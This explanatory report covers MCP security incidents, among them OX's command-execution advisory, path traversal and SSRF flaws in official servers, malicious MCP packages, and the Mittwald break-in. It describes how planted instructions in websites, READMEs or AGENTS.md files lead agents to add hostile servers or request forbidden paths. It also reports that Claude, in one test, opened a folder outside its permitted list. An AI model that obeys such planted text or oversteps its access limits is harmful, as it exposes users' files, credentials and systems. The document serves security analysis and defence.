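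OX's advisory describes 17 affected products, three of them unnamed. Most are web applications like Langflow. Some of these require an account, but anyone can register for one on Bisheng, a platform for business applications. OX also ran commands on six live platforms. Its own page reports no other successes, although flyingpenguin says OX "took over thousands of public servers".

The main announcement lists ten flaws with CVE numbers. At the time, developers had patched three, Upsonic's developers had added a warning, and the other six were still listed as reported. OX also identified earlier discoveries with the same cause, including the first MCP Inspector flaw and MCPoison.

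OX's main example among coding tools was the code editor Windsurf. The victim visits a malicious website and copies what looks like a useful prompt. When Windsurf later contacts the site, the site returns different text with hidden instructions. The agent then adds an entry to the MCP configuration file, and Windsurf runs its command without asking the user. OX calls this a "zero-click" attack, but the term fits only what happens after Windsurf receives the hostile text, because the victim has to copy the prompt first.

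OX found that Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot asked for at least one approval before such an edit. Their developers therefore did not consider it a vulnerability. OX objects that users may approve the edit without knowing what it contains, and VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* also says that this is not informed consent. Most people can't tell from an agent's request to edit a settings file that a new program is about to run.

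OX submitted a harmless test server to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it. bdtechtalks reports in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that GitHub rejected the submission and Cline never replied. The test is good evidence that most marketplaces did not review what they published, but it doesn't show how many people would have installed the server.

### Where the large numbers come from

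The figure of 150 million downloads seems to be the sum of three figures given by flyingpenguin: 73 million for MCP's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM (which connects applications to many different models) and 22 million for FastMCP (a library for building MCP servers). These add up to 152 million, but LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the Python kit, so one installation can count twice. More importantly, most copies of the kit are probably safe from this attack, because an attacker has no way to supply the command.

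The figure of 200,000 vulnerable instances has weaker support. OX found 7,374 servers through Shodan and, according to VentureBeat, extrapolated from them using a ratio. VentureBeat doesn't explain the ratio, but OX would have had to assume about 27 vulnerable instances for every one it found. This may be reasonable, since many company servers are hidden from the public internet, but those are also harder for a stranger to attack.

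Other accounts present this estimate as fact. bdtechtalks describes more than 200,000 "public servers" as potentially exposed, although OX found fewer than 8,000 public servers. VentureBeat first explains that OX estimated the 200,000 servers, but ends its article by saying OX "documented" them. The best-supported figures are the 17 products and the six live platforms.

### Whether the behaviour is a flaw

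OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin, quoting OX's report, Anthropic replied that "this design does represent a secure default". Anthropic considered the behaviour an explicit part of how local servers work and, by OX's account, left developers responsible for cleaning any input. LangChain, which makes a popular framework for AI applications, and the developers of FastMCP gave similar answers.

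According to VentureBeat, one reason for this position is that the STDIO transport exists to start programs on the machine that configured it, so anyone allowed to edit the configuration is already allowed to run commands there. A second reason is that if the kits restricted which programs could start, they would break legitimate servers, or attackers would move their code into an allowed program.

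OX replied that this leaves a difficult security task to thousands of developers, many of whom will get it wrong. It proposed that applications should start only servers from a fixed list, that the kits should block risky programs, and that developers should switch on a clearly labelled "dangerous" mode before they can use commands that vary. It also wanted marketplaces to require signed descriptions from verified developers. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told bdtechtalks that the dangerous mode would preserve everything MCP can do now.

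OX calls its solution a protocol-level fix that would "instantly" protect every product built on MCP. This is an overstatement. The command is in the host's settings and never passes between client and server, so most of these changes would be to the development kits, and each product would need to update its copy. The benefit would also vary a great deal between cases:

| Case | Who could supply the command | Would a block on varying commands, off only in a dangerous mode, have helped? |
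|---|---|---|
| CurXecute | Anyone who could post in the Slack channel | Probably not: Cursor has to start whatever servers its users choose |
| MCPoison | Someone who could edit the shared project | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Langflow | Any visitor | Perhaps, if the warning had made its developers reconsider the feature |
| Flowise | A user of the application | Probably not: its developers already knew the risk |
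| Letta and DocsGPT | A user who altered a web request | Yes: the developers did not offer local servers in their forms |
| Marketplaces | Anyone who submitted a server | No: a malicious server can start with an ordinary command |

Anthropic's argument is strongest for a person who sets up a server on their own computer. It also applies to a host like Cursor, which has to be able to start local servers to work with them. But the argument assumes that whoever writes a configuration entry has the right to run commands, which was false in all the cases above. Someone who posts in a Slack channel or signs up to a website has no such right. Cursor's developers were the right people to fix this in Cursor, by controlling who can edit the file and asking the user again after every change.

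OX's argument is strongest for Letta and DocsGPT. Their developers had left in a feature they apparently did not want users to have, and a safer default would have kept it off. A warning in the kit might have helped with Langflow, but its developers deliberately let users add local servers, so they might have turned on the dangerous mode anyway.

Flowise is harder to assign to either side. flyingpenguin's author, who promotes a competing security product, argues that Flowise did exactly what Anthropic asks of developers and still failed. Langflow's repeated repairs support this. But Flowise's filter was a list of approved programs, much like one of OX's proposals, and OX bypassed it in a single step. Developers and development kits can't easily make a stranger's command safe. It is safer to offer users a fixed list of servers whose commands and arguments they can't change than to accept such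 commands.

If an application must run users' commands, its developers can isolate those commands in a sandbox. Several companies that rejected OX's reports said they already do this. OX agrees that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but points out that an attacker could still use the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency or hide the source of other attacks.

Changing the kits would still be worthwhile. With a dangerous mode, honest developers would have to add only one line of code, and risky uses would be easy to find in a security review. Carter Rees, an AI executive interviewed by VentureBeat, argues that when so many independent teams make the same error, it is no longer just a developer mistake.

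### What has changed since

Nine days after OX first contacted it, Anthropic added a note to MCP's security policy advising caution with STDIO adapters. OX's researchers said the note "didn't fix anything", while Rees called it a meaningful step. As of 1 May 2026, VentureBeat reported no change to the way the kits start local servers.

Progress has been limited to individual products. LiteLLM fixed its flaw in version 1.83.7, and VentureBeat reports that DocsGPT, Flowise and Bisheng have also released fixes. At the time of its report, VentureBeat could not confirm a fix for Windsurf, the only coding tool in OX's tests that ran the attacker's command without asking for approval.

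## Reaching files and internal networks outside the permitted area

The attacks on Cursor and Langflow ran a program of the attacker's choice. Many MCP servers are dangerous even when attackers can't run their own programs, because the servers can read files or fetch web pages. Developers restrict these servers to part of the disk or network by checking each request. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found servers, including official ones from Anthropic and Google, whose checks let through requests they should have refused.

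### A folder with a similar name

Anthropic's Filesystem server lets an assistant list, read and write files on the user's computer. The user chooses the permitted folders during setup, and the server is supposed to refuse access to all others. *EscapeRoute*, by Beber of the security company Cymulate, describes two flaws that let an attacker bypass this limit. Both are forms of path traversal, in which an attacker uses a crafted file path to get outside the folder a program is meant to stay in.

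The flaw CVE-2025-53110 arose because the server only checked whether a requested path began with the same characters as the permitted one. If a user permitted the folder /work/reports and kept salary records beside it in /work/reports-private, the server treated the private folder as if it were inside the permitted one. A correct check would also make sure that the requested path either ends where the permitted path does or continues from there with a slash.

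The attacker can reach only folders whose names start with the permitted folder's name, but such names are common because people often copy a folder and add "old" or "backup" to the end.

### A link that led outside

The other flaw, CVE-2025-53109, could expose any file the server's account was able to open. It involves a symbolic link, a folder entry that points to a file or folder elsewhere. A program that opens the link gets whatever it points to.

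Suppose /work/reports contains a link called "summary" that points to a password file elsewhere on the disk. Anthropic's developers had expected this trick, so the server looked up where each link led. The mistake was in how it handled the result:

1. The server finds that "summary" leads outside the permitted folder and raises an error, which should end the request.
2. The code that catches this error was written for a different situation. A file that an assistant is about to create has no location to look up, so the server checks the folder that will contain it instead.
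3. The server therefore treats the forbidden link like a new file. It checks the folder that contains the link, /work/reports, and finds that the user has permitted it.
4. The server opens "summary" and reaches the password file.

In Beber's demonstration, someone with a limited account on a Mac created a link to the file that controls who has administrator rights, then asked Claude, which was running for a more privileged user, to read it. An attacker without an account on the machine or access to the other user's assistant would have to plant instructions for the model and also get a link onto the disk, perhaps inside a downloaded project.

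### How writing a file can run a program

An attacker who can write files anywhere can often run code too, because operating systems run some files automatically. On macOS, settings files in one folder determine which programs start when the user logs in. Beber created a link to a new file in that folder and got Claude to write the file through the link, which made the Mac open Calculator at the next login.

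Beber warns that an attacker could take over the whole system, but this would require the server or the host to run with administrator rights. Normally the attacker would get only the user's permissions, although those cover most of what is valuable on a personal computer.

In one test, Claude opened a folder that was not on the permitted list. It pointed this out and said it might be a security vulnerability, but only after it had opened the folder.

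Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released a fix on 1 July. Each has a severity score of 7.3, although the link flaw exposes far more. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) lists 0.6.3 as a safe older version for the folder-name flaw, while OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists 0.6.4 for the link flaw. Both also list 2025.7.1 as safe. CISA's assessment of the link flaw, copied in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-53109*, lists exploitation as "none".

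Sandboxing would have helped here, unlike in the WhatsApp attacks. If the user had run the server in a container that held only the permitted folder, neither flaw would have exposed the user's other files.

### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Git is the tool most programmers use to record changes to their code. Anthropic's Git server lets an assistant run common Git operations, and a setting is supposed to limit it to one repository. In January 2026 the security company Cyata disclosed three flaws in this server. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* explains them:

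| Flaw | Mistake | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68145 | The server never compared the requested repository with the permitted one | Use any repository the server could reach |
| CVE-2025-68143 | The tool for creating repositories accepted any location | Turn any folder into a repository and read its files through Git |
| CVE-2025-68144 | The server passed text to Git without checking it | Add an option that made Git overwrite a file |

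The last of these resembles the sign-in flaws, in which part of a web address became a command. The server's comparison tool expects the name of a version of the code, but Git also accepts options, which start with a hyphen. One option saves the comparison to a file. Because the comparison is usually empty, an attacker who supplied that option could erase a file's contents. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the server now rejects text that starts with a hyphen and checks that the rest names a real version.

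Hostile text that the model reads could trigger all three flaws, because the model chooses the values in a tool call. If the model followed instructions planted in a README file, bug report or web page to request a forbidden folder or add the dangerous option, the server would comply. Cyata's report is firm evidence of how the server handled such requests, but it does not measure how often a model would make them.

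An attacker who used this method to read files would still need the agent to send the contents out with another tool, because Git would return them to the model's context. Overwriting a file would cause damage immediately, without a second tool.

### Why the Filesystem server made it worse

Cyata's researchers also wanted to run code, which required a way to write files. Many users' setups allowed this, either through a connected Filesystem server or through a code editor that let the agent write files directly.

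The researchers first considered hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments. But the operating system runs a hook only if its file is marked as a program, and the Filesystem server doesn't mark files that way. Git's filters don't need this marking because they are commands stored as text in a repository's settings. Git runs a filter on a file when someone adds the file to the repository.

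The agent could therefore create a repository in a folder where it was allowed to write, then use the Filesystem server to add a filter to the repository's settings. When the agent added a file through the Git server, Git ran the attacker's command.

This attack did not require the Filesystem server to access anything outside its permitted folder, so fixing Beber's two flaws would not have prevented it. The server handled the settings file like any other text file. The settings were dangerous only because a program connected to the same agent would run what they contained.

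Cyata's claim that its findings work "on any configuration out of the box" is true of reading and overwriting files, but running code required the second tool.

Anthropic took much longer to fix the Git server than the Filesystem server. Cyata first reported on 24 June 2025 that the Git server did not enforce its repository limit, and Anthropic marked the report as informative the next day. It reopened the case in July, after Cyata had sent evidence of overwritten files and code execution, and committed a fix on 17 December. The initial response seems wrong, because a server that does not enforce its only limit is faulty even if no one has yet shown how much harm this can cause.

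INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) explains that the server now works out the real locations of the permitted and requested repositories, following any links, before comparing them. INCIBE gives 2025.12.17 as the first safe version, while Cyata and The Hacker News (2026) give 2025.12.18, which is the safer choice. Cyata also advises users to review which servers they run together. This is still worth doing after the update, because an agent that can edit the permitted repository's settings may still be able to add a filter there.

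### One build setting at Smithery

The flaws in the Filesystem and Git servers put each user's own computer at risk. At Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers written by other people, a single path traversal flaw endangered thousands of servers. The security company GitGuardian found it in June 2025 and described it that October.

To publish a server on Smithery, a developer supplied a repository containing the code and a configuration file. Smithery copied the folder specified in the configuration file and built the server from it, but did not check that the folder was inside the repository.

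GitGuardian's researchers set it to the folder one level up, which was the home folder of the account that built every server. They could not copy the whole disk, because the build failed if it included files that the account wasn't allowed to read. Their first build sent them a list of the files in the home folder, and the second sent them a file from that folder containing a credential for Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines Smithery used.

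Smithery needed this credential only to store finished servers. But Fly.io uses the same type of credential for storing software and for controlling machines, and this one allowed both. It covered 3,243 applications, mostly hosted MCP servers but also parts of Smithery's own systems. The researchers used it to run a harmless command on one server, which confirmed their full control of that machine.

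They also recorded the traffic reaching one hosted server and found an API key in a request, though it is unclear whether the key belonged to a real customer. An attacker could have done the same across the platform and collected keys to many other services. GitGuardian notes that most MCP servers use long-lasting keys instead of OAuth, so an attacker would have had plenty of time to use the stolen keys.

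GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had misused the flaw, and SC Media also reported no sign of exploitation. GitGuardian's summary nevertheless opens with the misleading claim that the vulnerability "compromised thousands of AI servers". The researchers had access to thousands of servers but describe running commands on only a few.

GitGuardian reported the flaw to Smithery on 13 June, and within two days Smithery had replaced the credential and completed its fix. Even with the flaw, a credential with narrower permissions would have let the researchers reach stored software but not the running machines.

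### From file paths to network addresses

The same trick can work on the paths in web addresses. GitLab's *GHSA-hxpf-9xvq-wph8* (2026) describes an MCP server for the licensing service NetLicensing. The server inserted a product number into a web address, and if the "number" contained the characters for "go up one level", the request went to the page for access tokens instead. The server normally hid the secret parts of tokens, but it handled this reply as product information and left them visible.

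That attacker could choose only a different page on the same service. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) lets an attacker make a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses, including internal ones. Companies often let machines on their own network connect to each other without a password, so an MCP server inside the network can reach systems that someone outside it can't.

Cloud machines are an especially attractive target because many can request temporary credentials from a metadata service, which has a fixed address that only the machine itself can reach. If an attacker gets an MCP server on the machine to fetch that address, the server returns the credentials as tool output.

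INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65056* (2026) describes a flaw in mcp-webresearch, a server that opens web pages for an agent. The server checked that a request used a web address but not where the address led. An attacker could therefore use prompt injection to make it open the cloud metadata service, and the credentials returned would enter the model's context.

Attackers can also use SSRF as a step towards writing files on a server. TROOPERS's *Breaking the Control Plane*, a conference talk summary, describes two flaws in a widely used server for Atlassian's workplace software. An attacker without an account could combine them to make the server send a request, write a file of the attacker's choice and then run code.

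### Five SSRF reports from one researcher

In October 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin announced that five organisations had fixed SSRF flaws he had reported. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, gives the main account and is careful to mark which details come from him:

| Organisation | The flaw | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Followed redirects without checking where they led | Google's own CVE record |
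| JPMorgan Chase | One of two fetching tools accepted any address | Mohiuddin |
| Weaviate, a database company | A setting accepted addresses outside Google's services | Mohiuddin |
| DINUM, the French government's digital directorate | Fetched addresses that others had supplied | Mohiuddin |
| The city of Tangerang, Indonesia | SSRF in the city's MCP server | Mohiuddin |

The best-documented case is Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases and web services. An attacker, or a model following planted instructions, could supply a path that made the web service reply with a redirect, an instruction to try another address. The toolbox followed the redirect even to an internal system. It cleaned the path it received but never checked where the request ended up.

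MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-14540, credits Mohiuddin with finding the flaw, which affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google's fix lets the toolbox allow or block ranges of addresses and protects against DNS rebinding, an attack that also worked against MCP Inspector.

Google gave the flaw a severity score of 8.0, while Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-14540* lists 6.1 on an older version of the scale. For the overwriting flaw in Anthropic's Git server, the score is higher on the older version, at 8.1 compared with 6.4 on the newer one. The scores are therefore a poor way to compare the two flaws unless both come from the same version.

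CISA listed exploitation of Google's flaw as "none" on the day the record came out. Shodan lists a 0.1% chance of attempted exploitation within 30 days, compared with 77% for mcp-remote.

Mohiuddin describes a flaw in a JPMorgan server that searches documentation. The server had two tools for fetching pages. One accepted only websites on an approved list, but the other fetched any address. JPMorgan's developers seem to have introduced the flaw themselves, since they had adapted the server from an Amazon project that did not fetch addresses supplied by the caller. They evidently knew about the danger, because they had protected the other tool. According to Mohiuddin, the bank's security team confirmed and fixed the flaw, which was of medium severity.

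The Weaviate flaw may not be in an MCP server. Mohiuddin describes a change to the settings of Weaviate's Google module, which sounds more like part of the database.

DINUM's server lets assistants search France's open data. Glama's *datagouv-mcp*, a copy of the project's documentation, advertises a public version that anyone can use without restrictions. If that version had the flaw, an attacker would not have needed to trick another user's assistant. Because the data is already public, the risk would have been to whatever else the server could reach.

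These accounts are plausible because Mohiuddin names organisations that could easily contradict him, but Google's record confirms only Google's flaw. According to Stanciuc, Mohiuddin also says that five US government MCP servers, one of which deals with veterans' claims, still have unresolved problems. Without confirmation from the agencies, these reports are best treated as allegations. There are no known victims of any of the flaws in this series.

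### Whether the repetition is structural

In May 2026 Mohiuddin argued that SSRF in MCP servers was a structural problem. He predicted that, if he was right, teams that had no code or owner in common would all make the same mistake. After the five fixes, he wrote that his argument was no longer a guess.

The prediction came true, but it was fairly likely to anyway, because SSRF is a common mistake in all software that fetches web addresses. Unrelated teams would probably have made it even if MCP had nothing to do with it. Mohiuddin was also looking for this flaw, and we can't tell much about how common it is from the five cases he found without knowing how many servers he examined and found safe.

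Similar flaws have been found outside MCP. *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, 2026) reports that a toolkit for adding AI to websites fetched files from user-supplied addresses without checking them. *Attackers Exploit Critical Flaw in MLflow* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw that attackers have used against a popular platform for AI developers. The security company Bishop Fox points out that OWASP, which publishes guidance on web security, has covered SSRF for years.

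Other old mistakes keep appearing in MCP servers. Akamai found database injection, missing sign-in checks and exposed data in three servers, one of which had a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10.

Mohiuddin has a better argument than the count of fixes. He makes it in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026, as the draft names him), a draft he submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. He argues that MCP servers are built on the assumption that requests come from an authorised host that has already checked them. But the model writes those requests, and a stranger's text can influence the model. The address that a tool receives may therefore come from an attacker even when the user is honest and has signed in. A developer who trusts the caller could easily overlook this.

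That is a good reason to expect SSRF to be more common in MCP servers than in similar programs, but it isn't proof. Researchers would have to compare the two groups to show this, and surveys that count flaws only in MCP servers can't do that.

The MCP specification says that servers MUST check their inputs, so the draft is wrong when it also blames the specification for having no binding security requirements. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41691 · Spring Ai Community+1 · Amc Security+1* (2026) describes a security library that failed to implement SSRF protections required by MCP's rules. That case involved addresses used during sign-in, so the requirement may not extend to every address a tool fetches. Still, developers seem to be ignoring existing rules, and adding more may not help much.

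The best-supported conclusion is that MCP probably makes an existing problem easier to exploit. It encourages developers to build many small programs that fetch addresses, and it lets a model choose those addresses after reading text from strangers.

### When fetching any address is the product

Some SSRF reports describe intended behaviour. Mohiuddin's draft cites a public report about Microsoft's Playwright server, which lets an agent operate a web browser. The security company CyberneticsPlus (2026) flagged the same server with an automated scanner, then accepted the developers' reply that a browser is supposed to open any address it receives. The company changed its scanner to stop counting such tools.

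It makes sense not to count browser tools as faulty servers, but a browser tool on a company's cloud machine may still reach the same internal systems as a faulty server. Whoever sets up the tool has to decide what it can reach, because its developers can't know where it will run.

Microsoft gave a similar answer about its document converter, MarkItDown, which researchers had also reported for SSRF. According to Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways*, a spokesperson said an attack would require a user to deliberately use the feature in an unintended way. This argument is less convincing when an agent uses the tool, because planted instructions can lead the model to supply a dangerous address without the user intending it.

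### Checking the destination instead of the text

Several developers fixed an SSRF flaw, but someone then found a way around the fix. A server for searching open data portals that use the CKAN software originally accepted any address. Its developer added a filter, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-53509*, it checked only the text of the website's name. Several names can refer to the computer the server runs on, and at least one of them got past the filter. The Filesystem server's developers had made a similar mistake when they compared the start of a path instead of checking which folder it led to.

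Even a check on the real destination can fail. On 2 December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) listed an SSRF flaw in mcp-fetch-server, a tool for retrieving web pages, with a severity score of 9.2. The flaw was in the functions meant to check an address and where it leads. It affects versions from 1.1.0 up to the fix in 1.2.0, and nobody is known to have exploited it.

With DNS rebinding, an attacker's website can lead to a harmless public address when the server checks it and to an internal one a moment later, when the server connects. Mohiuddin's draft therefore requires servers to check the numeric address when they connect. It says they should not normally follow redirects, and that if they do, they must repeat the check for each one.

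It also recommends that the operating system or container block connections to places the server doesn't need. This is more dependable than the server's own check because it still works when that check fails. Unlike the WhatsApp attacks, an SSRF attack has to reach an address the server has no reason to contact, so a network rule can block it.

Cloud companies can also make their metadata services harder to misuse. Petri reports that the newer version of Amazon's service protects better against SSRF, but that most machines on Amazon's cloud still use the older one.

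## Attacks on real users and companies

In September 2025 the software security company Koi found an MCP server that was stealing its users' email. People had downloaded this server from a public collection and could use it for real messages, whereas the WhatsApp demonstrations that spring had no known victims. Since then attackers have spread malware through fake servers on GitHub and broken into a German web host through its MCP server. Most of these attacks targeted ordinary software and did not require a model to follow a hostile instruction.

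### A server that copied every email

Postmark is a service that companies use to send emails such as invoices and password resets. It had published the code of its official MCP server on GitHub but had not yet put the server on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. According to Koi, a developer using the name phanpak copied the code and uploaded it to npm under the official project's name, postmark-mcp.

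The first fifteen versions worked as expected. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line of code that blind-copied (BCC) every email to an address on the developer's domain. Each message still reached its intended recipient, who could not see that a copy had been sent.

The server's code added the extra address after the model called the tool to send an email, so the attack did not depend on deceiving the model. An approval dialog could therefore show the right recipient and text and still give the user no warning. The tool contained no instruction to copy emails, so this attack does not illustrate Koi's complaint that an assistant will copy everything to a random address if a tool includes that instruction.

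Several defences proposed against tool poisoning would also have failed here. The attack resembles a rug pull, because the server became malicious after people had started using it. But by Koi's account nothing changed except the added line, so a host that compared hashes of the tool descriptions would have detected no change. Limiting the server's network access would not have helped either, since Postmark's own systems delivered the copies. Users who stayed on an older version they had checked would have been safe.

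Koi's automated scanner flagged the change in behaviour, and the company's researchers then found the line. Koi published its report on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The next day a public database of malicious packages listed the case. The entry, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), credits Google's open-source security team and confirms that the package sent out email data from version 1.0.16 onwards.

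The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. Existing copies kept working, so anyone who had installed the package still had to remove it. Postmark said it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package" and that its own services were unaffected, The Stack reported. Postmark advised users to look for suspicious activity in their email logs, where the extra address should appear.

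### How many people used postmark-mcp

Koi names no victims. It estimates the number of affected organisations as follows, and describes the result as a guess:

1. People downloaded the package about 1,500 times a week.
2. Perhaps 20% of those copies were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations.
3. If each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the developer received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day.

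The first figure is close to the package's all-time total. The Hacker News (2025) reports that phanpak uploaded it on 15 September and that it had 1,643 downloads overall. Some of those downloads were of the harmless versions, and npm also counts downloads by automated systems that copy or scan new packages. Koi offers no evidence for the 20%, and it treats each active copy as a separate organisation. The number of victims could be far below 300.

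The dates also weaken Koi's account of a trusted tool that became malicious. Koi writes that developers had made the package part of their daily work, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malware. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September. If that date and the date of the first release are both right, the package was harmless for two days. The developer may have planned the theft from the start and released the early versions to make the package look established, though nobody has shown this.

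Koi also describes the stolen material more broadly than the evidence supports. The added line copied only emails that an assistant sent through this server. A company's website would normally send password resets and invoices to Postmark directly, so the line could not have copied those. The case does establish that someone published an MCP server containing working code to steal emails, and that people downloaded it.

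### Fake servers on GitHub

Later attackers made much more effort to look trustworthy. One group copied an MCP server for Oura, a ring that records health data, and added malware. Straiker, an AI security company, found that the attackers had first created fake GitHub accounts, which they listed as contributors to the project while leaving out the genuine server's author. Straiker takes this omission as proof that a single group controlled all the accounts. It is at least strong evidence of deliberate deception, because an honest copy would normally credit the original author.

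The attackers then submitted their version to public directories of MCP servers, including MCP Market, where it appeared next to genuine ones. A developer searching there for an Oura server had no obvious way to tell them apart.

A larger operation, which the security company Island calls FakeGit, used the same kind of disguise. Island's *AgentBaiting* (20 July 2026) counts about 7,600 malicious repositories on GitHub. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or AI skills, which are packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a task. This part of the operation peaked in April 2026. The repositories delivered SmartLoader, a program that installs other malware.

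Island counted more than 600 listings of the fake skills and servers in public AI directories. Most marketplaces had accepted OX Security's harmless test server, and Island's count shows that criminals have got real malware into such directories. Island also measured more than 14 million downloads across the whole operation, but nine-tenths of the operation had nothing to do with skills or MCP, and a download does not necessarily mean a victim. Some of the repositories contained instructions for AI agents, so a model may have helped install the malware in some cases.

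### Malware that ran before any tool call

On 26 November 2026 the software security company Apiiro described two fake MCP servers aimed at users of the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. Traders there earn points that may entitle them to free tokens, and the servers purportedly checked a trader's points and eligibility. Users had to download a server from GitHub and add it to the settings of a host such as Claude, Cursor or Cline.

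The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports that Apiiro ran one of the fake servers on an isolated Windows machine. Code attached to the server's main function started a hidden task as soon as the host launched the program. The server installed the software it needed and, after about 18 seconds, downloaded an encrypted file and loaded it into memory. On a later start, it reached the same point in about seven seconds. All this happened before the agent had called any tool.

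The attackers relied on the host to run whatever command the configuration entry contained. They did not exploit a flaw in the coding agents or plant instructions for the model. An approval dialog for a tool call would have appeared too late, so the user's only real chance to refuse was when adding the server.

The download contained two malicious programs. One, called Beretta, steals saved data. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), it targets about 200 applications, including browsers, cryptocurrency wallets, password managers and chat programs. The other monitors the clipboard, where a computer keeps copied text. When the user copies a cryptocurrency address to make a payment, the program replaces it with one of 23 addresses that belong to the attackers. The user then pastes the wrong address and sends the money to the attackers.

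A sandbox would probably have limited the damage, unlike in the WhatsApp attacks, because Beretta needs direct access to the user's files. A server running in a container without those files would have had little to steal.

### How the attackers got to the top of GitHub's search results

The two MCP servers were part of a wider campaign that Apiiro calls MIOU. When Apiiro reported it, the campaign had 36 live repositories, most of them disguised as trading bots and wallet tools. Apiiro ran 54 GitHub searches that a developer might make, and a MIOU repository came first in 18 of them.

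The attackers did this by faking popularity and activity. Apiiro examined 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the repositories, and 1,222 of them appeared to have been created in batches. A bot had made 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded changes to the code, which made the projects look actively maintained. Developers often use stars and recent changes to judge an unfamiliar project.

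Postmark-mcp had been on npm, where companies such as Koi scan packages. The MIOU servers ran directly from a copied GitHub repository, so scanners that check only package collections missed them. GitHub had removed 17 of the repositories by 26 November, but the attackers were still adding new ones two days later. ThreatRoundup advises users to install servers only from the relevant company's GitHub account or from a directory that verifies its publishers.

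### How much money the campaign took

The 23 addresses had received about $49,900 at 16 November prices. Apiiro excluded transfers between the attackers' own wallets, but the amount received may still differ from what victims lost. Apiiro did not say how many victims there were.

It is also impossible to tell how much of the money came through MCP. Only two of the 36 repositories were MCP servers. The first payments arrived in February 2026, but the earliest repositories that researchers have linked to the campaign date from April, so some of the money probably came from other fake projects or from an earlier campaign that used the same addresses.

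Three other wallets show clearer signs of theft. Someone sent each of them just enough cryptocurrency to cover transaction fees, and within three minutes the wallets were empty. Apiiro concludes that the attackers held the keys, as one would expect if Beretta had stolen them. This suggests that the campaign had real victims, but again it does not show that any of them had installed an MCP server.

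### An instruction file that added a server

In October 2026 the security company Forever Security found a hostile AGENTS.md file on a customer's machine. Developers use these files to give coding agents standing instructions, such as how to test a project. This one registered a hostile MCP server.

An AGENTS.md file is plain text and can't change a host's settings by itself, so an agent presumably had to act on it. If so, this is the only case here in which an attacker clearly relied on a model following planted instructions. It resembles the CurXecute demonstration, in which a Slack message led Cursor's agent to add a server. But agents are supposed to follow AGENTS.md files, so they have less reason to reject instructions there than in a stranger's message.

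### Data that reached the wrong customers

The servers in those cases were malicious from the start or became so later. Companies have also exposed customers through MCP servers they built and ran in good faith.

Asana, which makes project-management software, launched an MCP server in May 2025. In early June the company discovered a bug that could show one organisation's data to users at another. It took the server offline for almost two weeks and said about 1,000 customers were affected. Asana attributed the exposure to its own mistake and reported no attacker. It is unclear how much data users at other organisations saw.

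No one deceived the model in this case either. The server could answer a user's honest question with another company's records, and the model had no independent way to check who owned them. The user might not have noticed, since an assistant may combine several records into one summary.

In November 2026, an MCP server at Chainstack, which runs computing infrastructure for blockchain applications, accepted requests without authentication. The server had full rights over a cluster, a group of machines managed as one system. Anyone who could reach the server could use those rights without a stolen password or a cleverly worded message.

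### The break-in at Mittwald

The best-documented attack on a company's own MCP server took place in autumn 2026 at Mittwald, a German web host whose customers are mainly agencies that build and run websites for other businesses. Mittwald offered the server so that customers could manage their hosting through an AI assistant instead of mStudio, its control panel.

Robert Meyer, Mittwald's managing director, published a timeline on 7 November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, and David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, both summarise it:

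| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 October | The attacker first tests a flaw in the MCP server |
| From 23 October | The attacker behaves like an ordinary customer, opens test accounts and tries simple injection attacks |
| 27 October | The attacker opens another account and exploits the flaw five minutes later |
| 4 November | Mittwald notices unusual behaviour, blocks the first account and turns off the MCP server |
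| 5 November | Mittwald blocks projects with traces of the attacker and disables mStudio logins and SSH access |
| 6 November | Mittwald has examined 56 compromised projects and finds no others |
| 7 November | mStudio and SSH access return |

Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports that Mittwald did not notice the attacker until eight days after the successful attack on 27 October and two weeks after the first test. Meyer said the attacker had disguised the attempts and used diversions. The first test also fell on an evening when many companies were rushing to fix PHP2Shell, a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

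### What the stolen tokens opened

The attacker read the session tokens of customers who had used the MCP server. A session token shows that someone has already logged in, so whoever holds it can skip the password and any second check, such as a code sent to a phone. Two-factor authentication therefore did not protect these customers from the theft.

Each token gave its holder the customer's own rights in mStudio, including access to every project the customer could manage. This matters more at a host for agencies, because one employee's account may cover the websites of many clients, who may never have heard of MCP. Mittwald gave agencies template letters for informing these clients.

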